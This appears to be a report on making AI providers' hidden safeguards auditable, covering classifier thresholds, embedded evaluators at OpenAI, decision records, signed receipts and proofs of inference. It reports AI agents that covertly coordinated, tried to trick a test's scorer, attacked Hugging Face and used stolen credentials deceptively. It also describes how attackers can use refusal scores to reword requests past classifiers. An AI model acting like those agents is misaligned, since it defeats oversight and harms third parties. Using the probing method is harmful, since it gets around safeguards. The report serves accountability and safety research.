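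When an operator asks about one reply, the concerns also apply more to some details than to others. Naming the classifier that stopped the request, with its version number, would reveal little about the model's design and nothing about other customers. The classifier's threshold is more sensitive, but a provider could show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and tell the operator only whether the decision was close.

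### Finding the cause of one suppressed reply

Suppose OpenAI gave an auditor Astra's weights and nothing else. The auditor could ask Astra the student's biology question many times to see whether it refuses. If Astra always answered, the original refusal probably came from something outside the model or from instructions the auditor did not have, but the auditor could not tell which from the weights.

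Astra's weights would not show a classifier's threshold either. Suppose a classifier gives each request a score *s* between 0 and 1, and OpenAI's software blocks the request if *s* ≥ *t*. The student's question scores 0.62. If *t* is 0.6, the student gets a refusal, and if it is 0.7, the student gets an answer. Astra's weights are identical in both cases. An auditor who also had the classifier's weights could calculate that *s* is 0.62, but could not find *t* in them, because it is a setting in the software that uses the score.

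An auditor who can see scores might work out the threshold by testing. If every request scoring 0.59 or less gets through and every request scoring 0.61 or more is blocked, *t* must lie between those values. Queries can replace disclosure here, as Goyal and colleagues found for some of their tasks. But the result applies only to the account and day of the test. OpenAI might use a different threshold for other accounts or have changed it since the student asked.

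Routing and Astra's two refusal policies for cybersecurity are harder to reconstruct. A copy of the weights would let an auditor study how the model behaves under each policy. But to find out which policy applied to a particular request, the auditor would need two pieces of deployment information, the account's risk status at that moment and the rule that used it.

The experiments with hidden objectives are most relevant when the cause lies in the model, as when Anthropic chose to limit some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training. An auditor with the weights could train the model further on AI research tasks. If the missing skill came back quickly, that would suggest the model had kept some of it. Training records would be more direct evidence, because they could show what Anthropic had tried to limit and why.

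## What auditors working inside a provider are given

Training records, routing rules and logs exist only inside the provider, so an auditor who needs them has to persuade the provider to share them. OpenAI shared a large amount of internal material with outside investigators in July and August 2026, after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. The investigators published the terms of their access along with their findings.

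### Six days at OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. These findings come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra did the work with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit.

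OpenAI first gave the three investigators two days on its premises at the end of July. It invited them back twice in August, for two days each time, to fill gaps that their drafts had pointed out. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
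5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The others resemble questions that METR had proposed in a blog post a day before the agreement. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had also wanted such investigations to establish how an agent's motives arose from its training. The agreement left that out, and also excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate.

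Within those limits, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' original reasoning, which OpenAI's customers never see, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

But the investigators could not query the main model, an internal prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the agents had done, but could not rerun the main model with one instruction changed to see whether it would behave differently.

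### Who chose the evidence

The investigators also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's servers and had to ask for each dataset. For the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts. On the second visit, they learned that OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Such a search is likely to find the agents that attacked and miss those that read the messages but didn't join in, so the transcripts can't be used to estimate what share of the agents took part.

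After METR noted the gap in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which was to include every ExploitGym agent whose records mentioned the place where the messages were stored. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many individual transcripts had small gaps.

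This check is valuable because it does not rely on the provider's word. If OpenAI had left out a large group of agents, many of the 100 messages would have had no author in the transcripts.

The material was harder to analyze than to obtain. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers interfered with this work until the company provided a version of the model without them. The agents produced more than a thousand pages, which contained some serious mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

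GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR found that its analyses often took the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies in the analyses but said they might have missed some.

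### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' public report except the general scope and terms of the work. Their private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' original reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public one, so the investigators had to paraphrase others.

Readers cannot see what OpenAI removed, but the report's first page states that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The investigators also admitted that knowing a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions during drafting and editing. They nevertheless stood by their conclusions.

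One commenter in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates a crash. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

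The report is fairly strong evidence about what the agents did, because the investigators read original records and tested how complete they were, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI said that the outside work had informed its analysis and that it had used advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see that document before publication and did not check its claims.

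In a second exercise, which overlapped with the first, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher into OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 to test the system that monitors its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could use internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI devices that stayed in the building.

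OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. This time METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

Deeper access to systems had therefore come with weaker rights to publish. METR had accepted a similar compromise earlier in the year for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' original reasoning, but it could disclose only the non-public information they approved.

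### From a pledge to four agreements

In September, Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside auditors who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff, and to give them the same level of access as employees. According to thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that his company would do the same. Altman called this "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

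On September 22, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow. The principles give the company time to fix problems before assessors make those problems public, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued for more access because outsiders usually test a model shortly before its release, which is too late. The Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI used internally and did not intend to release, so tests of finished products could not have caught it. Apollo also pointed out that many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every use.

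In October, METR proposed that outside experts would "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee" studying the same questions would have, including access to training code and the company's simulation tools. Mother Jones quotes the passage in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce and Goodfire are research laboratories that study and test AI models. The announcement sets common rules for matters such as a secure workplace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication timing, but the four agreements differ a good deal. A dash in the table means the term is unknown.

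| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training |
| **Duration** | – | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | – |
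| **Systems and data** | Saved versions of the model, training and test records, and monitoring records, all from that run | Selected models, code, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Selected models, the tests and their results, and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
| **Staff** | – | Employees OpenAI has authorised; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved | – |
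| **Publication** | – | Two public reports | No public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| **Redaction** | – | Confidential material, but not merely because it is unfavourable; Apollo can explain the effect | – | – |
| **Payment** | METR takes none for such assessments, but accepts free access and tokens | – | – | – |

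Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at a task. A fault in the rewards can teach the model to cheat, so a large training run is worth inspecting. OpenAI and METR also plan to assess OpenAI's monitoring again, but they have not yet agreed on the scope.

These terms apply only to OpenAI. An operator building on Claude cannot assume that Anthropic's embedded evaluators will have the same access or the same right to publish.

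### How Apollo's agreement works

Apollo's terms are the clearest of the four. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published on October 1, it had named four claims that any developer should be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not reward a model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests find no tendency in the model to do so.
- The model never attempted it while the company used it internally.
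- The company would detect reasoning that led towards it.

The pilot covers the same four subjects, so OpenAI largely accepted Apollo's questions. But OpenAI did not accept Apollo's argument for employee-level access. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead describes "scoped rules of access".

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes some of the rules for Apollo's access. Apollo can study relevant code and training results, including a model's reasoning and the rewards it received, and can query versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

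The last rule is hard to enforce because an assessor who cannot see a document cannot easily tell whether OpenAI had a good reason to withhold it. Apollo's right to explain publicly how a gap affects its conclusions makes the rule more useful. If OpenAI withheld a month of monitoring records, for example, Apollo could report that it had been unable to check that month, and readers would know not to be reassured by the lack of findings.

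A separate rule covers what Apollo learns in conversation. For example, an OpenAI engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. According to the terms thezvi quotes, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

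Apollo's terms protect OpenAI from rumours and from mistaken claims by engineers. But some of the most useful information in the Hugging Face investigation came from conversations. Several researchers told METR's team that the models involved had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. The transcripts covered only July and could not have shown this, but the team could publish it as something staff had told them. Under Apollo's terms, a remark like that would need OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence.

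### Does this amount to employee-like access?

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its announcement that METR's first assessment is "less expansive" than METR's own proposal, which called for a broad survey of misalignment. The two compare as follows:

| | METR's October proposal | The November agreement |
|---|---|---|
| What METR examines | Misaligned behaviour across the company | One large training run |
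| Code and infrastructure | Similar to an employee's access, including training code | Records and saved models from that run, on agreed terms |
| Who sets the priorities | The outside experts conduct independent experiments | METR, within the chosen run |

The agreement gives METR some freedom it lacked in July, when its investigators had a fixed list of questions and could not query the main model. METR can now decide what to look for within the run and experiment on saved versions of the model. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, called the scope extremely narrow but thought the four collaborations were a reasonable first step.

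Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx said employees help assessors find their blind spots, because employees know what an outsider has failed to ask about.

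OpenAI replied in a statement to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said it was giving them "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The company also has a legitimate security concern. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. Someone with full Slack access could read about unreleased products, customers and colleagues' private affairs, most of it unrelated to safety.

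That is a reason to limit access, but it does not make limited access "employee-like". Unlike ordinary employees, the November assessors mostly cannot search for an unfamiliar system, ask a colleague about it and follow up the answer without getting each step approved. The critics are right that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, at least in this first phase. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes independent assessments. thezvi notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's promise and suspects a retreat from it, though he still welcomes the work.

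thezvi also objects that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An operator might care about this more than about Slack, because much of what it knows about the service comes from OpenAI's own promises.

### The dismissed researchers

Some of the sharpest criticism came from three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report and whom OpenAI had recently dismissed. All three said the November terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wanted.

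One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, even though Altman had already promised them much broader access. Balesni asked his colleagues why these negotiations were happening at all, and nobody had a good answer.

thezvi gives the ostensible reason for the dismissals as inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. He leaves open whether they were justified. The researchers have an obvious grievance against OpenAI, but Balesni also had first-hand knowledge of how it negotiated, which most of the other critics lack.

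Whoever is right, the dismissals may affect how well embedded assessment works. An engineer who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may answer an assessor's questions as briefly as possible, even when OpenAI has approved the conversation. The assessor would have trouble telling whether the engineer was being cautious or didn't know the answer, and could not find out from a list of authorised employees.

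### Money and other ties

METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have provided access and tokens. The Hugging Face investigators estimated that they used about $400,000 of free API credits in six days. OpenAI also raised the investigators' API rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, which they needed to get through the transcripts in time.

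Refusing a fee removes one reason to please the company, but METR still depends on OpenAI for future access. The investigators' admission about their editing suggests that this dependence has some effect even on people who try to resist it.

Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several research projects, including tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals. This experience probably makes its team better at finding problems, but it also gives Apollo a working relationship with OpenAI to protect.

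Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. It will use its own software to help OpenAI monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Declining is a sign of independence, but it is unusual for an impartial assessor to examine a company that might still buy it.

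Mother Jones argues that an investigation is not truly independent if its subject can decide much of what the investigators examine and set different terms for each of them. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, a conflict of interest the magazine discloses. The argument is sound for any conclusion about the company as a whole, but it has less force for a narrow claim about one training run, provided METR can choose its own samples and report what it could not see.

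### What an operator would get from this

The Hugging Face investigation produced something close to what the airline wants. Because OpenAI had kept detailed records and let outsiders read them, the investigators could establish, for some individual agents, which messages the agent had read, what it did next and what reasons it gave itself.

The November agreements give customers nothing similar. OpenAI says the first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. None of the four assessors is assigned to examine the classifiers and routing that handle customers' requests, or required to answer customers' questions. If the airline sent Apollo the request ID of a vague reply about refunds, Apollo would have no obvious authority to look it up.

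Embedded assessors are better suited to checking general claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add evidence for claims about safety capabilities and mitigations. One claim that would matter to operators is that the provider signals every intervention to the caller. An embedded assessor could test it by reading the code that handles requests, listing every rule that can change a reply, and checking that each one sets a status field.

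A random sample of a few thousand requests could easily miss a safeguard as rare as Fable 5's hidden one. An assessor who could read the rules, or search the logs for every request that triggered one, might find it on the first day. Even then, the airline would learn only that such a safeguard existed. Explaining a particular reply would require several additions to the arrangement.

The audit's scope would have to include the service that customers use, with its production classifiers, routing, added instructions, account settings and current version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, so the public had only OpenAI's word that they worked. An assessor inside the company could compare the tested configuration with the one on the company's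 servers.

The assessor can look up a decision about an individual request only if the provider stored a record of it. Reading the current rules would not show which rule applied last month. If the operator has zero data retention, the record would have to be useful without the content of the request, or the operator would have to supply that content from its own logs.

Operators could give the assessor the IDs of replies they had received, and the assessor could look up each one in the provider's records, adapting METR's check on the transcripts. Because the operators would supply the IDs, the provider could not improve the result by selecting convenient examples. If 100 randomly chosen replies all turned up with the right model and status fields, the assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the operators' replies were missing or wrong.

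Apollo has the right to publish reports on its four claims, although OpenAI can still limit the evidence in them. For a customer's case, an auditor needs a different permission, to answer the operator privately and within days. The answer could simply name the component that intervened and its version, and say whether the rule worked as the provider intended.

The work would also have to continue after a pilot ends, because a provider can change a classifier at any time. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks and Apollo's lasts four months. The July review of OpenAI's monitoring covered the system as of July 21 or earlier, and OpenAI was already expanding that system while the researchers were there. If an operator's replies get worse in the month after the assessors leave, the operator would need someone who still has access.

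## Records that would let an operator reconstruct a decision

An auditor can explain the airline's vague reply only if the provider kept records. A decision record is a stored account of what the provider's system did to one request, and under which rule and version. Providers already keep logs, but a log that contains only a request and a verdict leaves out much of what an auditor needs.

*Brain API* (2026), which presents software for controlling AI agents through policies, compares two kinds of record. A plain log holds a request and whether the system admitted it. A fuller record also holds the options the system considered and the one it chose. An auditor could answer all six of the paper's questions from the fuller record, but only two from the plain log. The fuller record's perfect score is unsurprising because its designers also wrote the questions. The plain log's failures are more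 informative. An auditor could not use it to determine which component had served the request, what the alternatives were, or whether the decision could be reproduced.

### What the record would contain

Several proposals cover parts of a suitable record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a time-ordered log for organisations that build or deploy language models. Each entry has a unique identifier, a timestamp, and identifiers for the model and the deployment. Separate types of entry record triggered safeguards and configuration changes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including classifiers, and report the exact model and system version.

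*ClinGuard* (2026), a framework for coordinating clinical care, includes a sample record of a patient's move to a nursing facility. The record contains the care procedure's version, the policies applied, and a hash of the patient's data at that moment. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if the data changes. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) stores a hash of the policy's source text beside its version number, so nobody can attach an old version number to a new rule without detection.

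None of these designs was made for a customer trying to understand one reply from a hosted model. The record below combines them and adds three fields, marked "synthesis". All its values are invented. Suppose a passenger asks the airline's tool, "My flight was cancelled. Am I legally owed my money back?" and gets a vague answer with the stop reason `end_turn`.

| Field | Value for this reply | Question it helps answer | Source of the idea |
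|---|---|---|---|
| Request identifier and time | `req_4417`, November 9, 14:02 | None alone; it links the record to the airline's log | Ojewale and colleagues |
| Model version | The requested model, build 31 | What happened; would it recur? | Ezell and colleagues |
| Safeguard versions | Input classifier 14, output classifier 9, legal-advice rule 6 | Would it recur? | Beshane |
| Steps that acted, in order | Input classifier flagged the request; system added an instruction; model replied; output classifier passed the reply | What happened? | Ezell and colleagues |
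| Rule category | Legal advice | Why? | *ClinGuard* |
| Alterations | Prompt: one instruction added. Reply: none | What happened? | Synthesis |
| Margin | Just over the threshold | Would it recur? | Synthesis |
| Account history | Played no part | Why? | Synthesis |
| Retention | Record: 12 months. Text: 30 days | None; it sets the deadline for asking | Ojewale and colleagues |

The airline's engineers could see that the system had added an instruction, which no status field had shown. They could also see that it did so because classifier 14 had mistaken a question about refunds for a request for legal advice. They would still need the provider's policy documents to learn why it has a rule about legal advice. While classifier 14 is in use, it will probably misclassify similar questions, though a small change in wording might avoid the error.

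A rule and its version are better evidence of how a decision was made than the model's own explanation. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the targeted groups sometimes reclaim. Adding explicit definitions to the instructions changed the models' justifications more than their decisions. Among the systems tested, WildGuard reported whether a request was harmful but not under which category, while OpenAI's moderation model gave a score for each category but not the threshold.

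The airline has to keep its own part of the evidence. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests that companies ask whether their logs capture each call to an outside model, the output returned, and the model's version. If the airline did not log the request identifier, it could not find the provider's record.

### Replay, change notices and appeals

Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail shows the order of events but not whether one caused another. The record in the example shows that the system added an instruction before the model gave a vague answer, but the model might have been vague anyway. To find out, someone has to run the request again.

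Ezell and colleagues say investigators may need the model version, runtime environment and settings, such as the random seed, from the original incident. Even then, a replay may produce different words, because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently from run to run, and a tiny difference can change one token and then everything after it. An auditor should therefore compare rates across repeated runs. If the model answers the passenger fully in 17 of 20 runs without the added instruction and in 3 of 20 with it, the instruction is almost certainly the cause.

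A replay of this kind needs frozen copies of the model, the classifiers and the added instruction. Drawing our sources together, we also suggest that the provider keep these copies for as long as the record itself, which would require storage and some computing. The provider would have good reason to keep customers away from an old classifier with known weaknesses, so an auditor would have to run the replay.

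Change notices would help with recurrence. Ezell and colleagues want developers to log changes to training and other system components for each new model version, and to share the log with investigators on request. The idea of sending customers a short version is again this report's synthesis. One entry might read: "November 3: input classifier 14 replaces 13. More requests in the legal-advice category may be affected." If the airline's answers had become vague that week, its engineers would know where to start looking. The notice discloses no threshold or example of a blocked request. Anthropic published something similar when it retrained Fable 5's biology classifier, so such notices are feasible.

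When the record shows a mistake, the operator needs a way to have it corrected. In the audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues, an incident entry records when someone noticed the problem, who assessed it, what evidence they used, what they decided and what must happen next. An appeal could use the same structure, although the procedure described here is this report's own synthesis. The airline would send the request identifier and its objection, and the provider would have to answer by a set date. The provider would need to name the step that acted, say whether the rule worked as intended and explain what will change, not just report that it had reviewed the case and upheld the decision.

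Providers would have little established practice to draw on when building this procedure. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent.

### Who may read the record

A provider could show the operator the full record, share an outline with the operator and give the details only to an auditor, or show the record only to an auditor, who would answer the operator's questions.

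| Who reads it | What the airline learns about the refund reply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, in full | Every field, plus the text of the added instruction, the score and the threshold | An attacker with an account learns the same things |
| Operator in outline, auditor in detail | A legal-advice safeguard altered the prompt, with its version and date | The airline needs the auditor to learn how close the decision was |
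| Auditor only | "A safeguard changed this request, and it was a mistake" | The airline has to trust the auditor and wait for an answer |

The middle arrangement has the most support in the literature. Ojewale and colleagues propose that organisations share signed references to their records, along with a few harmless fields such as version identifiers, so that an auditor can check the link without seeing the rest. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs in an incident report and keep fuller ones for investigators. The third arrangement, in which only an auditor reads the record and then answers customers' questions, is a synthesis that builds on embedded assessment.

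For most requests, the outline seems the best choice. Anthropic already returns a category even for biology and cyber refusals, so adding the step, the version and whether anything was altered would give attackers little more help. A record that only auditors can see makes sense when the existence of a check has to stay secret for a while, such as while a provider investigates a stolen API key.

### Checking that the record is true

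The provider writes the record, so the airline would need a reason to believe it. A signed receipt is the simplest safeguard. In Beshane's prototype, the system applies a policy to a request, stores a record of the decision, and returns a digitally signed receipt. The receipt contains a sequence number and hashes of the request and the record. If the provider later produces a different record or denies that the original exists, the customer can use the receipt to show the mismatch.

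Providers can also chain records together. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, calculates a hash for each record from the record's contents and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is the record, H is the hash function and ‖ means the two pieces are joined. If someone changes record 50, hash 50 and every hash after it will change, so an auditor who has kept a later hash will notice.

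Logging slows a system much more if the system waits until each record is safely in storage. On one Apple computer, Beshane measured a median of 0.14 milliseconds per request without waiting and 16 milliseconds with waiting. A user would not notice either delay, but throughput fell from about 27,000 requests a second to about 242. At the slower rate, a provider with a billion requests a day would need about 48 such logs running in parallel. Beshane took these measurements on one small prototype that tests text patterns, built after an earlier version had failed to reproduce its published performance.

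A receipt proves only what the provider wrote down. The provider could leave a record out before sealing the log, show different customers different histories, or name the wrong model. An operator could check the model's name from outside with Fang and colleagues' factual fingerprints, but these often fail to detect added instructions. The provider needs a stronger method to prove what ran.

**Hardware attestation** relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use one to prove that a safety check ran before an agent replied:

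1. The company publishes the code of the check, and anyone can calculate its hash.
2. The company loads the code into the TEE, which calculates the same hash for itself.
3. The company loads its private agent, which customers never see.
4. The agent handles a request under the check, and the code computes a hash of the request and the reply.
5. The TEE signs a document containing both hashes, with a key that customers can trace to the chip maker or cloud company.
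6. The customer verifies the signature and compares the hashes.

The method caught all 210 simulated attempts to alter the check, the document or the reply. It made the check and the reply 25–38% slower, and each signed document added about 0.1 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent.

Customers can easily read too much into a valid proof, which would show that a check had run but not that its answer was right. One check in the experiment caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its alarms were false. Jin and colleagues also called all their models, including that check, through outside APIs, so the proof covered the code that made the calls but not what happened on the other companies' servers. The method also needs public code, while providers keep their classifiers secret. An auditor could perhaps inspect a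 private classifier and vouch for its hash, though Jin and colleagues did not test this.

The hardware may also fail. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the strength of the evidence depends on the type of trusted execution environment (TEE), an up-to-date list of expected hashes, and trust in the manufacturer. *Crossroads* (2026) cites published attacks that produced forged attestations on hardware already in use.

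**Cryptographic proofs of inference** can show which model produced a reply without relying on trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a hash of the model's weights, which commits it to that model without revealing them. After a reply, the provider produces a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model turned this input into this output. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes existing systems of this kind as impractical for commercial services. The proofs are slow to produce, and they require the model to calculate only with whole numbers, which modern AI chips do inefficiently.

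### Proving a sample of the replies

IMMACULATE reduces the cost by asking for proof of only a few replies. Guo and colleagues designed it to catch providers that save money by serving a cheaper model, rounding its weights too far or billing for tokens that the model never produced. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model it claims to serve.
2. With each reply, it sends the customer a hash of the model's scores for the possible next tokens. It keeps the data behind the hash for a while, at most about 1 kilobyte per token.
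3. An auditor sends ordinary-looking requests, waits for each reply, and only then asks for proof.
4. The provider reruns the request on the full-precision model, forcing it to choose the same tokens, and proves how far the two sets of scores differ.
5. The auditor flags the reply if too many tokens show a large difference.

The comparison allows for harmless rounding errors, which would make an exact match impossible. It scores the difference at each token from 0 (identical probabilities) to 1. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, an unaltered copy differed from the reference by more than 0.1 on 0.017% of tokens, a version with 8-bit numbers on 1.7%, and a much smaller Llama model on 11%.

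One reply is often not enough. The test flagged between 1.3% and 10.3% of replies from 8-bit versions, and at least 42% of those from substitute models. If a provider cheats on a share α of requests and the test catches a share *d* of the affected replies, the number of audits needed for a 95% chance of catching it at least once is

*N* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α*d*)

With α = 10% and *d* = 1%, *N* is about 3,000. A large provider could handle that many audits a day, although each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original reply. Recording the scores for every reply slowed the service by only 0.3–1.0%.

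The prototype built by Guo and colleagues produces its proofs inside a TEE on an ordinary processor, although they describe the method as working without trusted hardware. The method avoids the need for TEEs on the graphics chips that serve customers, for which they cite an overhead of about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips.

IMMACULATE is much less suited to rare interventions. Fable 5's hidden safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor would need about a million audits to detect it if the test caught 1% of affected replies, or about 25,000 if it caught 40%. At 3,000 audits a day, the first would take 11 months and the second just over a week. Guo and colleagues estimate a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 in their main tests. At that limit, the million audits in the 1% case would produce about ten false alarms and about three real detections.

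The method might still expose a secretly added instruction, because the rerun starts from the text the customer sent, but Guo and colleagues did not test this. If a classifier blocks a request before the model runs, there is no model calculation to prove.

| Method | What it proves | Measured cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed receipt (Beshane) | The provider committed to this record | 0.14 ms, or 16 ms with safe storage | Whether the record is true or complete |
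| Attested check (Jin and colleagues) | This code handled this request and reply | 25–38% slower; server 18.5 times the price | Whether the check was right; what outside services did |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed model produced this output | Too slow for commercial use, according to Guo and colleagues | Anything before or after the model |
| IMMACULATE (Guo and colleagues) | Sampled replies came from a close match to the claimed model | 0.3–1.0% lower throughput; each proof 400–900 times slower than a reply | Rare interventions; classifiers; routing decisions |

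None of these methods could show that treating refund questions as legal advice was a sensible rule, even if the provider proved every step of how it processed the airline's request. For most operators, a signed record and an auditor who can inspect the system would probably be more useful than a proof of inference, because the missing information is usually about the parts of the system around the model.

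### The case for and against giving reasons

The basic argument for giving reasons is that customers cannot correct or work around a decision they don't know about. Critics of Fable 5's hidden safeguard felt that a tool should either do what someone asks or refuse openly (Fortune, 2026). *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarises studies in which people generally preferred refusals that came with an explanation and an alternative. Providers benefit too, because an operator who knows which rule was triggered can send a useful report of a false alarm.

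Precise reasons for a refusal help people get around safeguards, which is the strongest objection to disclosing them. Suppose a classifier blocks requests that score 0.60 or more. An attacker who sees the scores can reword a request and watch its score fall from 0.80 to 0.74 to 0.66, knowing that each change helps. If the reply shows only "blocked: cyber", those three attempts look the same. Coarse categories remove much of the attacker's advantage, so the "margin" field should stay in the auditor's part of the record. The attacker still learns whether each attempt got through, but any visible refusal reveals that. A provider could measure the remaining risk by showing the categories to one group of testers and not to another, then comparing how often each group gets past the safeguards.

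Restricting who can read the records protects the details better than delaying their release, as long as the auditor doesn't leak them. A one-week delay would make an attacker who needs ten rounds of feedback wait ten weeks. But an attacker with many accounts could try many wordings at once, and the airline would get only vague answers for another week.

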